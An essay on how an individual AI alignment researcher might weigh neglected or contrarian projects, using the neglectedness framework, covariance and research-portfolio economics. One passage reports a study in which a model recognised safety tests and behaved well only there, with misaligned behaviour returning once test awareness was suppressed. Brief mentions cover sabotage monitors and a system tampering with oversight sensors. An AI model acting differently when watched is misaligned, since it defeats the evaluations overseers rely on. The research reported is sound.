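# Choosing neglected or contrarian projects as an individual AI alignment researcher

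## What it means to choose a neglected project

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. According to the *AI safety technical research career review*, a practical solution must leave the systems useful enough to compete with less safe ones, and must keep working as the systems improve. Nobody has found such a solution yet, and researchers are pursuing many partial approaches. Anyone who enters the field has to choose among them.

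Suppose a newcomer can either join a line of research that several teams share or start on an idea of her own that almost nobody pursues. If she joins the shared agenda, she gets weekly talks with a supervisor, working code, and colleagues who will catch her mistakes. Programmes such as SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety, offer supervised projects. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT has offered one on measuring how well models infer what a user wants. She thinks her own idea is somewhat less likely to work than the shared agenda. Does the fact that so few people are working on it make up for that?

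One common argument that it does comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The argument began as advice to donors. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that philanthropists could improve most at the first step, choosing a cause, because they asked the fewest critical questions there. It set out to choose causes more systematically through an existing project, GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* gave three criteria for choosing which areas of American policy to fund: importance, tractability and crowdedness.

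The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then put numbers on the idea, with help from staff at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra person does is a product of three terms:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

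These factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the product is what someone choosing a problem wants to know.

An extra person adds proportionally more effort to a neglected problem. One more person is a 10% increase on a problem that already has ten people working on it, but only a 0.1% increase on a problem that has a thousand. If the problems are equal in scale and solvability, the extra person does a hundred times as much good on the one with ten. This assumes logarithmic returns, a form of diminishing returns in which each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. With N people at work, the total solved grows as log N and the next person's contribution shrinks as 1/N. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely to be logarithmic for broad problem areas, because people take the best opportunities first.

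The formula gives so much weight to neglect because it assumes diminishing returns, but that assumption is least reliable at about the scale where a lone alignment researcher would want to apply the formula. In a note, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* allows for increasing returns, where each added person contributes more than the last, in issues with fewer than 100 people working on them. Many alignment agendas are smaller than that.

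An area is neglected when it receives little work relative to what it could usefully absorb, so a headcount is also a poor measure of neglect. A commenter under *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that nobody searches Tolkien's *The Silmarillion* for insights into how neural networks work, but that this direction isn't neglected because the right amount of effort to spend on it is zero. Conversely, a large field can still be neglected. Tuberculosis research gets about $800 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) compares it with cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people but gets roughly 100 times the research money.

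Even a real shortfall doesn't always make a project a good choice. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, and uses ageing as its example. Very few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing directly, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. A great deal of ordinary biomedical research also contributes indirectly, and it would not show up in a count of ageing researchers.

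Michael Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, objected that people usually choose between interventions rather than causes, whereas the framework "assesses problems, not solutions". On this view, neglectedness is a proxy for the difference one's own effort would make, and anyone who can estimate that difference directly should do so. A commenter writing for 80,000 Hours replied that direct estimates suit interventions with a track record, but that in new areas the quality of the cause is a better guide. This reply has some force for a first alignment project, which rarely has a track record.

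Others have since applied the framework to choices narrower than causes. 80,000 Hours now says readers can use it to compare projects within an area, such as research into malaria and research into HIV. Effective Thesis' *Navigating Your PhD Topic Choice* applies it to a single student's topic, ranking anti-ageing research above cancer research, all else equal. But malaria research is itself a whole field. 80,000 Hours already notes that narrowly described causes tend to score better than broadly described ones, and this problem gets worse as the choices get narrower, because any project described finely enough has exactly one person working on it.

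Coefficient Giving, the funder that first used neglectedness as a criterion, now applies it less strictly. It puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and will enter a crowded field if the field is important enough.

### Three rules that sound alike

"Work on something neglected" can mean choosing a problem few people work on, an approach whose success doesn't depend on the same assumptions as everyone else's, or an idea the field disagrees with. A newcomer's idea could meet any one of these criteria and fail the others.

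The advice to work where few others do is based on diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher is choosing between an agenda that others are working on and an idea of her own, and a result on either is worth 100 units, whether or not the other also succeeds. If nobody else existed, she would have a 10% chance of solving the agenda's problem and a 4% chance of succeeding with her own idea. Each project's standalone expected value is its chance of success times its worth, ignoring everyone else, which is 10 for the agenda and 4 for her idea. Now suppose the other researchers have an 80% chance of solving the agenda's problem without her. If her attempt is independent of theirs, she makes a difference only if they all fail and she succeeds, which has a 2% chance (10% of the remaining 20%). Her marginal value, the difference her work makes given what everyone else is doing, is therefore 2 on the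 agenda but still 4 on her own idea, since nobody else is working on it.

The ranking flips only because the others' chance of success is as high as 80%. If it were below 60%, the crowded agenda would still be the better choice. The calculation doesn't include the number of people working on the agenda. A newcomer has more room to contribute alongside fifty researchers who are unlikely to succeed than alongside three who have nearly finished.

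Looking for projects with different assumptions means looking at covariance, which measures how far two projects tend to succeed or fail together. It compares the chance that both succeed with what that chance would be if they were unrelated. Covariance is positive when the projects tend to succeed or fail together, zero when they are independent, and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. Variance describes a single project, and is the spread of its possible results around their average. A long shot and a safe bet can have the same expected value but very different variance.

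People often borrow the case for low covariance from investing. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a stock with a 95% chance each year of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. An investor who puts everything into it every year has the best expected return available but will almost certainly be broke within a century. A commenter replied that investment returns multiply from year to year, while the results of most altruistic projects add up, so lower variance alone does not justify giving up expected value. That seems right for most alignment projects, since their results are not reinvested in the next project. The most likely justification for low covariance is instead that a second approach is worth more when the first has failed. According to another commenter, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, backs both faster decarbonisation and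 carbon removal because each matters more if the other falls short.

A contrarian project is one that most of the field judges unpromising, not just one that few people work on. Taking up ageing research, for example, means disagreeing with many scientists about what is feasible. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, offers a contrasting case. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that a researcher could much more easily have a massive impact by working on models that reason at length before answering than on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can name. Few people were then working on reasoning models, so the area was neglected, but choosing it was hardly contrarian when a leading team was urging everyone to do so.

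A project can be in an area with few researchers and still share its assumptions with an existing method. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, recalls that very few alignment researchers worked on language models around the time of GPT-3. One of his projects from then trained models on written feedback. He regards it as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. Both methods depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and both fail where people can't.

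Interpretability, by contrast, is a busy area whose tools can work where others fail. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a pattern associated with awareness of being tested from the model's internal activity, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at roughly 8%. Another test of the same kind would probably have had the same blind spot, even if few people had thought of it. Google DeepMind concludes that work on internals has different failure modes (conditions under which a technique may not keep a system safe) from standard machine learning. One episode can't establish that in general, but it does show that nobody can infer how likely techniques are to fail together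 from the number of people working on them.

### Neglect in published advice on alignment projects

Advice for alignment researchers covers neglectedness much less than advice on choosing causes does, and some of it omits the subject. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, after time in the mentoring programme SERI MATS, asks about a possible project. They include whether there is a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI, whether a mentor could give meaningful guidance on it, and whether feedback will come within a week or a day. Others concern resources, excitement and how easily the researcher could leave the project. None concerns who else is working on the topic. A researcher could still account for neglectedness in the believable story by considering what would happen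 without her, but the mentorship question will often count against an idea that nobody else pursues.

Perez does consider other people's work, but mostly for individual projects. If another group seems to be doing the same thing, he recommends talking to them for half an hour, which almost always reveals a different problem or angle. If the problem really is the same and the others have made progress, he would join them or switch to something else. He also tells collaborators to try each new model generation early, while there is plenty of easy work left. When choosing a topic, however, he is content to start from what people in the field already talk about. He warns that following promising results wherever they lead suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor checks the direction.

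One reader thought Perez's method would lead to mediocre projects. Choosing projects that are quick and that others discuss will reliably produce publications, the reader commented, but with almost no counterfactual impact, since somebody else would have done similar work anyway. Perez answered that some promising agendas get very little good execution, and that a fast team can double the amount of good work on one of them. He added that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or overstaffed should ignore his method. He attributed the disagreement to whether alignment lacks ideas or people to carry them out. The dispute is narrower than it looks, because an agenda on which one team can double the good work is neglected by 80,000 Hours' own measure, however much people talk about it.

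Google DeepMind's team is the most explicit about this, writing that "neglectedness matters" because a less explored setting has more easy discoveries left in it. They pair this with comparative advantage, which is what a person does well relative to their other options and to other people. 80,000 Hours similarly advises coordinating groups to work out the ideal distribution of people across problems, see how the current distribution should shift, and then ask who is best placed to move. A few others make neglectedness a criterion from the start. *Some AI research areas* includes it among the scores for each field, and the company AE Studio states a preference for neglected agendas in *The Neglected Approaches Approach*.

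Such advice is hard to act on because there are few figures on how many people are working on each problem. The 2026 post *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes a public tracker of these numbers, which its author had looked for and not found. Arb Research reviewed the field's output in 2025, but it used only public information and acknowledges that it mostly captured work that is easy to write up as a paper. An idea that looks neglected may therefore already have several people working on it who haven't published anything.

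Even if a newcomer is right that few people work on her idea, there are three objections to choosing it. First, researchers may have joined the popular agenda because it is good, and avoided her idea because they examined it and found it weak. Second, working on something nobody else works on may deprive her of the supervision and feedback she needs to become a competent researcher, which would hurt this project and every later one. Third, if she sets out to differ from the field, she may choose ideas because they are unpopular, with no better reason to think they are true.

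## When overlap with other researchers' projects changes a project's value

When the newcomer compared her own idea with the shared agenda, a result on either was worth 100 units whether or not the other also succeeded. But the value of one result can depend on another. A second solution to a problem is often worth little, and some results are useless until another is available. In both cases, what her project adds depends on whether it tends to succeed in the same circumstances as everyone else's work.

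### Three ways for results to combine

If existing work A succeeds with probability pA and a researcher's project B succeeds with probability pB, the chance that both succeed is pA·pB + Cov(A,B). The first term is the chance that both would succeed if their outcomes were independent, and the second is the covariance of those outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

If the benefits add up, each success is worth 1 whether or not the other project succeeds. The expected total is pA + pB, and B contributes pB. The covariance between the projects doesn't affect this total, even if they always succeed or fail together. Benefits roughly add up when the projects address separate problems. For example, a way to stop models flattering their users is worth about the same whether or not somebody else finds a way to stop them helping with cyberattacks.

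If A and B are rival solutions to one problem and a single success is enough, B matters only when it succeeds and A fails. That chance is B's own chance of success minus the chance that both succeed:

value added by B = P(B succeeds and A fails) = pB(1 − pA) − Cov(A,B)

Overlap now counts against B. *Picking Winners* (2017), a paper on choosing startups, states the same goal more generally: pick a fixed number of candidates to maximise the chance that at least one wins. *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming* (2016) says drug companies face this problem too when choosing which compounds to research. It notes that strong but highly correlated candidates can be less likely to include a winner than slightly weaker ones that cover more of the possible outcomes. Correlation also weakens defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points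 out that several safeguards protect no better than one if they all have the same failure modes.

If both results are necessary, A is worth nothing without B, and B adds the whole chance that both succeed:

value added by B = P(both succeed) = pA·pB + Cov(A,B)

The covariance term now has the opposite sign, so overlap helps. *Putting all eggs in one basket* (Dubey, Sahi and Wang, 2024) works through several cases of this kind. In the simplest, a manufacturer needs two inputs from one supplier, and each shipment has a 50% chance of arriving. Both inputs arrive half the time if they are shipped together, but only a quarter of the time if they are shipped separately. In another case, an army must disable two communication networks. Firing at both with the same missiles raises the chance of disabling both and the chance of disabling neither, and lowers only the chance of disabling exactly one,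 which is of no use to the army.

Many problems fall between needing one success and needing all of them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) models a fund with 40 investments, each with a 4% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a startup worth over a billion dollars. If the investments are independent, the fund has roughly a 20% chance of producing no unicorns. Correlation between companies in the same sector raises both that chance and the chance of three or more unicorns. An investor who needs one unicorn should therefore prefer independent companies, while one who needs three can benefit from correlation.

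In all these cases, B raises the overall chance of success by the probability that B succeeds and the outcome depends on it. This rule also helps with mixed cases, which are probably common in alignment. For example, two groups might be building rival methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, while a third works out how to retrain deceptive models. A developer needs one working detector and the retraining method. The second detector helps only if it works, the first one fails, and the retraining works, so its builders have reason to avoid relying on the same assumptions as the first detector. They have no such reason to avoid the retraining group's assumptions, and sharing them could even help.

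### How much overlap a small project can stand

Suppose that A has a 0.30 chance of success, and that the newcomer would raise this to 0.31 by joining. If she started B instead, it would have a 0.02 chance. She should compare that 0.02 with the 0.01 she would add to A, because A has its 0.30 chance without her.

| How B's successes line up with A's | Cov(A,B) | B adds, if one success is enough | B adds, if both are necessary |
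|---|---|---|---|
| B succeeds only where A fails | −0.006 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| A also succeeds in half of B's successes | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B succeeds only where A does | 0.014 | 0 | 0.020 |

Suppose a researcher could join project A and raise its chance of success by 0.01, or start project B, which has a 0.02 chance of success. If one success is enough, B helps only when A fails, so she should start B if A would fail in more than half of the cases where B succeeds.

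If both results are necessary and nobody else will attempt B, however, joining A adds nothing, because a success on A is useless by itself. B is the better choice even if it is independent of A, and better still if the two overlap. In this example, the strongest case for neglected work is that it supplies a missing piece others' work depends on, regardless of whether it differs from the rest of the field.

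When A and B are rival solutions, B reaches its break-even point with little overlap. The correlation coefficient, which rescales covariance to lie between −1 and 1, is only about 0.06 there, and most people would call two projects with that correlation unrelated. The coefficient is a poor guide because B succeeds much more rarely than A. Even if A succeeded every time B did, the coefficient would be only about 0.22. It is easier to suppose that B has worked and ask how likely it is that A has worked too.

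Projects that share no technique can still overlap, because their chances of success both depend on how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, A has a 0.55 chance of success and B has a 0.035 chance. If it is hard, A has a 0.05 chance and B has a 0.005 chance. The averages are still 0.30 and 0.02, and the projects are independent once the difficulty is known. But B succeeds mostly when the problem is easy, which is also when A tends to succeed. A would succeed in about 49% of the cases where B does, so B adds 0.01025 rather than 0.014, which removes nearly all of its advantage over joining A.

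The other main source of overlap is shared assumptions, which are often hard to see from inside a field. *Uncorrelated Bets* suggests looking at a set of investments and asking what belief they all share. In its example, Founders Pledge's climate fund aimed for net-zero emissions and left out work to help people adapt to a hotter world, such as cheap air conditioning. A commenter from Founders Pledge replied that adaptation could be another bet if there were promising options. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* similarly warns investors that a fund that looks diversified across sectors may still be exposed to common risks through where its companies are and what types of founders they have.

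In AI safety, the idea of covering different assumptions goes back at least to *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017), a post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had funded some of the early research. Its example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work was controversial but which the post considered quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This argument can justify a project that most researchers expect to fail, but only if its assumptions have some chance of being true. In the example above, cutting B's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.01 would make it no better than joining A, even with the most favourable overlap possible.

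### The dispute over variance

People often make the case for a varied field by comparing it to a financial portfolio. A 2022 Alignment Forum post about treating AI safety as a complex system prompted a dispute over that comparison. The post accepted that an individual researcher may do best to focus on the single most promising approach, since people gain from specialising, but argued that a whole field shouldn't. If researchers judge approaches similarly, they will crowd into a few areas, and the field will fail if those areas don't produce results. Its example was early safety work, a large share of which went into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Few safety researchers were studying deep learning more broadly, which later looked at least as promising.

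A commenter who works on interpretability thought the analogy to investing was mistaken. Investors accept a lower expected return to reduce variance, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should want the largest expected reduction in risk, regardless of variance. On this view, the allocation of people should depend mainly on each person's comparative advantage and on whether adding people brings diminishing or increasing returns. The commenter still thought a diverse set of projects was probably good because of what the field would learn from it, but didn't find this obvious.

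Bardsley (1999) makes a similar argument about public agricultural research in *The optimal management of research portfolios*, using a 1970 theorem by Arrow and Lind. When a project is small relative to the economy and its returns don't rise and fall with national income, a government should judge it by expected value alone. It should fund the best projects until their marginal returns fall, even if they take up most of the budget, without trying to build a "balanced" portfolio.

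Bardsley then rejects this conclusion because of how managers supervise scientists. When a project with only a 10% chance of success fails, the manager learns almost nothing about whether the scientist did good work, but learns a lot when a project with a 90% chance fails. Rewarding scientists by results therefore makes the rewards for risky projects depend heavily on luck, and giving each scientist a mix of projects makes that easier to bear. This gives each laboratory manager a reason to diversify, but gives laboratories no reason to differ from one another. It is nearly the opposite of the Alignment Forum post's advice that individuals specialise and the field diversify.

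Bardsley explicitly excludes projects that depend on one another and adds up the benefits of those that succeed. That seems reasonable for much of agriculture, where farmers can use both a better wheat and a better vaccine for sheep. When benefits add up, covariance between projects doesn't affect expected value, so a risk-neutral government can ignore it. Much alignment work consists of rival attempts at the same problem, so this conclusion doesn't apply to it.

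The commenter was right that variance is the wrong thing to minimise, but covariance also affects the expected result. In the example, the field either solves the problem or doesn't, so if the chance of a solution is P, the variance is P(1 − P). With A alone, the chance is 0.3 and the variance is 0.21. Adding an independent B raises the chance to 0.314 and the variance to about 0.215. If B instead succeeds only where A fails, the chance is 0.32 and the variance is about 0.218. The B with the least overlap is therefore the best one even though it produces the most variance, and minimising variance would favour a B that succeeds only where A does and so adds nothing.

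Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, reach the same conclusion for companies choosing research projects. They consider projects that are substitutes and either succeed or fail. With a fixed budget, the best plan is the one most likely to produce at least one success, whether the company is cautious or reckless. A project that succeeds under the same conditions as an existing one adds no value. Negatively correlated projects are worth having even if the decision-maker enjoys risk.

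College applicants, for example, can attend only one school and care mainly about their best offer. Guidance counsellors advise them to apply to a mix of safe and ambitious choices. In economic theory, that hedging had tended to be considered suboptimal, and the recommendation was to apply to the best schools that might admit the student (American Economic Association, *Diversifying college applications*, 2026). *Hedging When Applying* (Ali and Shorrer, 2025) showed that the counsellors' advice makes sense once admissions are correlated. A rejection from one school then makes a rejection from more selective schools more likely, so a second ambitious application offers little protection if the first one fails.

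Comparative advantage and returns to added people therefore settle where researchers should go only if successes in different areas add up. If they are alternatives, the chance that one area succeeds where another fails also matters. The Alignment Forum post wasn't entirely clear about this either. Besides the financial analogy, it argued that safety depends on several factors that multiply together, such as a technical solution, its cost and the safety culture of the lab that builds the system, so neglecting any one could ruin the rest. That is a good reason to work on all of them, but it doesn't support the advice to make uncorrelated bets, because positive covariance between the factors raises the expected value of their product.

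Risk-neutral people can also have a reason to diversify when an option might disappear before they learn how good it is. A commenter under *Uncorrelated Bets* imagined two charities, one of which looks worse today but might look better with more evidence. If that charity is likely to close before the evidence arrives unless it gets funding, giving it some money now can maximize expected value. An alignment approach could similarly disappear if the last person who understands it moves on. The argument applies only if someone would later return to the approach, and it is much weaker if a good write-up would preserve most of what that person knows.

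### Why competitors choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that competition leads researchers to spread out too little, even if less overlap would make their projects more valuable. They begin by observing that several people often make the same discovery independently, and they quote the biologist Peter Medawar's view that Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found the structure of DNA very soon if Watson and Crick hadn't. When teams are searching for the same thing, society benefits mainly from the best result and gains nothing when a second team finds it again. But the teams care very much who comes first, because the winner takes most of the reward, which may be a patent in industry and is the credit for priority in pure science.

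In their model, two teams each choose a project from a line that runs from 0 to 1, one from the upper half and the other from the lower half. The closer together their choices are, the more positively correlated their results will be. Society receives the higher-quality result, minus the cost of both projects. The team that produced it is paid the full value of that result, and the other team gets nothing. The teams are alike and risk-neutral, and each knows the other's costs and prospects but not its choice.

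Dasgupta and Maskin model two teams that each choose a research project along a line, where projects closer together are more correlated. They assume that unusual research strategies cost more, for example in materials, so costs are lowest in the middle of the line and rise towards both ends. This gives the teams a reason to stay near the middle and society a reason to weigh variety against expense. They prove that when each team chooses what is best for itself, the two projects end up more correlated than society would want. If a team moves away from its rival, the rival becomes more likely to succeed when that team fails. This benefits society and the rival but not the team that moved, so it doesn't move far enough.

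Competition for credit can lead a lab to duplicate another lab's work even when a different project would do more to make a solution likely. Suppose one lab is pursuing a standard approach with a 0.30 chance of success. A second lab can copy it so closely that both succeed or fail together, or it can try an unusual, independent approach with a 0.15 chance. A solution brings a total credit of 1, split equally if both labs succeed. The second lab's expected credit is then 0.15 from copying and 0.1275 from the unusual approach. If it maximizes expected credit, it will copy, which adds nothing to the chance of a solution. The unusual approach would have raised that chance by 0.105. Choosing it would have lowered the second lab's expected credit by only 0.0225 and raised the first lab's by 0.1275, because the first lab would share credit less often.

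The bias arises because unusual projects cost more. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if projects differed only in how correlated they were, risk-neutral teams would make their projects as different as is best for society. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied a similar winner-take-all contest and found that neither society nor firms preferred correlation for its own sake. The two papers are compatible, since a team in Dasgupta and Maskin's model doesn't want to resemble its rival either and favors the usual approach only because it costs less.

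Dasgupta and Maskin's main proof also assumes that results are distributed symmetrically, with very good ones as likely as very bad ones. That poorly describes a field where most attempts fail and a few matter enormously. But they reach the same conclusion in a second version, where each project either succeeds or fails and has at most a 50% chance of success. All projects cost the same in this version, but unusual ones are less likely to work. This is closer to the position of the newcomer, who thinks her own idea is less likely to work. The conclusion holds even if the winner doesn't take everything, as long as a team gains more from succeeding alone than from succeeding along with its rival.

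Most of the paper assumes that the success of similar projects is positively correlated, and that the correlation weakens as projects become less similar. A footnote notes that basic research may differ, because sometimes only one approach to a problem will work and nobody knows in advance which. If one team has found it, the others haven't, so their chances of success may be negatively correlated. In the earlier example, this is the case where B succeeds only where A fails and adds its full 0.02. It would help a lone researcher to know whether she is in this situation, which arises only when the approaches are true alternatives. Two approaches that both become easier with better tools, or with a more cooperative model, may still succeed together.

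In a separate part of the paper, where projects are independent, Dasgupta and Maskin find that competition can make teams choose projects that are too risky. A gamble gives a team a better chance of beating a rival that has done well, even if the rival's result would have been good enough for society. A contrarian who responds to crowding by picking the riskiest project available may therefore make things worse. The correlation result favours a project that succeeds in different circumstances, which may be fairly safe, and Dasgupta and Maskin don't conclude that researchers should take more risks.

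Other models give different answers about what competition does. In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) found that stronger competition among firms increases the variety of projects they develop, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Farrell and colleagues describe how firms can diversify too much, because a firm that expects to succeed on one path may also work on another to stop its rival from patenting the alternative. In the philosophy of science, Philip Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can push scientists towards less popular approaches, where they wouldn't have to share the credit for a lone success. Theory alone can't establish that alignment researchers choose overly similar projects. Whether they do depends on how the field hands out jobs and credit, and on how many more resources an unusual project requires.

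Dasgupta and Maskin were more willing to generalise about academics, who in their view "work on projects which are far too similar". But even they called it a tentative conclusion that too many discoveries are repeated, and they excluded independent confirmation of a result from their argument. A second team may follow the first team's method closely and still do valuable work if it is checking the first team's finding that a safety technique works.

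A newcomer can learn from the model that her own career prospects will tend to understate the value of an independent approach. In the two-lab example, copying looks slightly better if she wants credit, but the unusual approach looks much better if she wants the problem solved. If she cares mainly about the problem, she should accept somewhat worse career prospects to avoid overlap. She still has to believe that the unusual approach has a real chance of working, because the entire 0.105 gain comes from the cases where it works and the standard one fails.

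### When joining beats starting

This assumes that, apart from the overlap, effort is about as well spent on a new project as on an existing one. With increasing returns, the new project may be a much worse use of it. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves say that society should pursue only one project if increasing returns outweigh the benefits of diversification.

Farrell and colleagues work out when to concentrate effort on one project and when to spread it across several, assuming that each project succeeds or fails independently. Let ρ(e) be a project's chance of success given effort e, and ρ′(e) the rate at which more effort raises that chance. The answer depends on ρ′(e)/(1 − ρ(e)), the share of the remaining chance of failure that a little more effort removes. If this share rises with effort, all the effort should go into one project. If it falls, the projects worth pursuing should receive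 equal effort. Each additional project also has a fixed cost, which limits how many are worth pursuing.

Suppose one year of work gives any approach a 10% chance of success. Spending one year on each of two independent approaches gives a 19% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Spending both years on one approach is better if that raises its chance above 19%. Constant returns would be enough, since the second year would add another 10 percentage points and bring the chance to 20%. When the chances are high, concentrating can be better even with diminishing returns. If the first year gives a 60% chance and the second raises it to 85%, one approach is slightly better than two independent ones, which together have an 84% chance.

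Positive covariance between approaches strengthens the case for concentrating on one. If a year of work gives each of two approaches a 10% chance of success, but they would always succeed or fail together, splitting two years between them leaves the overall chance at 10%. Spending both years on one approach is then better if the second year raises its chance at all. Splitting helps most when the two approaches never succeed together, which makes the overall chance 20%.

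If one success is enough, the newcomer's work on B can add at most B's own chance of success, which is 0.02. Joining A added only 0.01 in the example, as one might expect of a large, well-staffed project. But A could be a team of two that needs a third person to run experiments it can't manage now. If joining A raised its chance of success by 0.03, she should join it, however little B overlaps with it.

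The interpretability researcher who objected to the financial analogy thought that returns in a new area probably increase at first, because research is very hard to do completely alone, and diminish later. The researcher wasn't sure where returns start to diminish, given how small AI safety is compared with machine learning as a whole. 80,000 Hours also allows for increasing returns in very small areas. If both are right, joining a small existing team may be better than joining a large one or starting a project of one's own.

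The same commenter suggested that alignment work might reduce risk only if it is fully mature. A nearly reliable method could be of little use against a very capable system, and bringing one method to maturity may take most of the available effort. If so, the best plan would be to put everyone on the path most likely to produce a mature method. This is the case where both results are necessary, applied to the stages of a single method, since each stage is worthless if the others fail. The argument applies less if unfinished methods have some value. For example, a developer would be safer with a monitor that catches half of a model's sabotage attempts than with no monitor, even though that monitor is far from mature.

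Increasing returns can also favour starting a new project if others will join it. Suppose that A has a 0.30 chance of success, and that A and B are independent. A newcomer could raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 0.31 by joining A, or to 0.314 by starting B alone. If two people left A to join her on B, A's chance would fall to 0.28, but B's would be 0.12, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 0.37. Most of the value of starting B therefore depends on whether two other people would join her, which she can find out long before she knows whether B works.

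## What can be inferred from the fact that few people pursue an idea

The newcomer's estimate of her idea's chance of success does not yet account for how few people work on it. Other researchers have also been choosing among ideas, and many of them know more than she does. If they usually recognise good ideas, the fact that few of them chose hers is evidence against it, and she should lower her estimate.

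### Neglect as evidence

Suppose that one alignment idea in ten is promising, and that researchers neglect 30% of the promising ideas and 90% of the unpromising ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, they would neglect 30 of the 100 promising ones and 810 of the 900 unpromising ones. A neglected idea would then have about a 3.6% chance of being promising (30 out of 840), while a popular idea would have about a 44% chance (70 out of 160).

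These figures depend on how researchers choose. The table keeps the number of neglected ideas at 840 and changes only which ones they are.

| How researchers choose | Promising ideas they neglect | Unpromising ideas they neglect | Chance a neglected idea is promising | Chance a popular idea is promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They favour promising ideas | 30% | 90% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Their choices have nothing to do with promise | 84% | 84% | 10% | 10% |
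| They avoid every promising idea | 100% | 82% | 12% | 0% |

The field in the last row chooses as badly as possible, and even there neglect raises an idea's chance only from 10% to 12%. When most ideas are neglected, neglect can count heavily against an idea but never much in its favour. Someone who thinks the field has terrible judgement therefore has a good reason to avoid its popular agendas, but that belief barely helps them choose among the rest.

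The newcomer also has her own opinion of the idea. Suppose she would approve of 80% of promising ideas and 20% of unpromising ones, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the field's. If neglect carries no information, her approval raises the idea's chance of being promising from 10% to 31%. If the field chooses well, her approval raises a neglected idea's chance from 3.6% to 13% and a popular idea's from 44% to 76%.

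If the field chooses well, a popular idea she likes is about six times as likely to be promising as a neglected one she likes. But her work may add more to the neglected idea. If returns are logarithmic and the two ideas would be worth the same if promising, the better choice depends on how many people work on each. With three people on the neglected idea, the popular one is the better choice until it has about eighteen. Based on headcount alone, the neglected idea would be the better choice as soon as the popular one had more than three.

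How much she should lower her estimate therefore depends on why researchers choose the projects they do.

### The case that alignment selects for easy problems

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thinks alignment researchers mostly choose their problems badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, he compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most of them choose problems for being easy, even though solving those problems wouldn't remove any likely obstacle to humanity's survival. He mostly assumes this, linking to other posts for the argument, and tries to explain how it happened.

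His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. It is much easier to see that Bob has results than to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. Across a field, this process leaves most people working on easy problems, even if everyone starts with good intentions.

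AI companies also influence which ideas get pursued. Wentworth describes the head of an AI lab who wants to win the race to build very capable AI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker believes alignment is too hard to be compatible with racing, while another has views that, interpreted loosely, might permit it. The lab adopts a version of the second thinker's views, regardless of who is right. One LessWrong commenter estimated that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading labs, which would give this bias a lot of influence.

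Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch away from hard problems. A third researcher, Carol, notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by saying that the easier version is still useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the harder one. Wentworth says that arguing her out of one justification only leads her to another.

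Even if Wentworth is right about selection, neglected ideas aren't necessarily better than average. If researchers choose by ease, and ease is unrelated to value, they neglect promising and unpromising ideas equally often. The newcomer is then in the second row of the table, where neglect is not evidence either way and her idea keeps its 10% chance. That chance rises only if the promising ideas are the hard ones. Wentworth believes they are, but he acknowledges that the selection process would look the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

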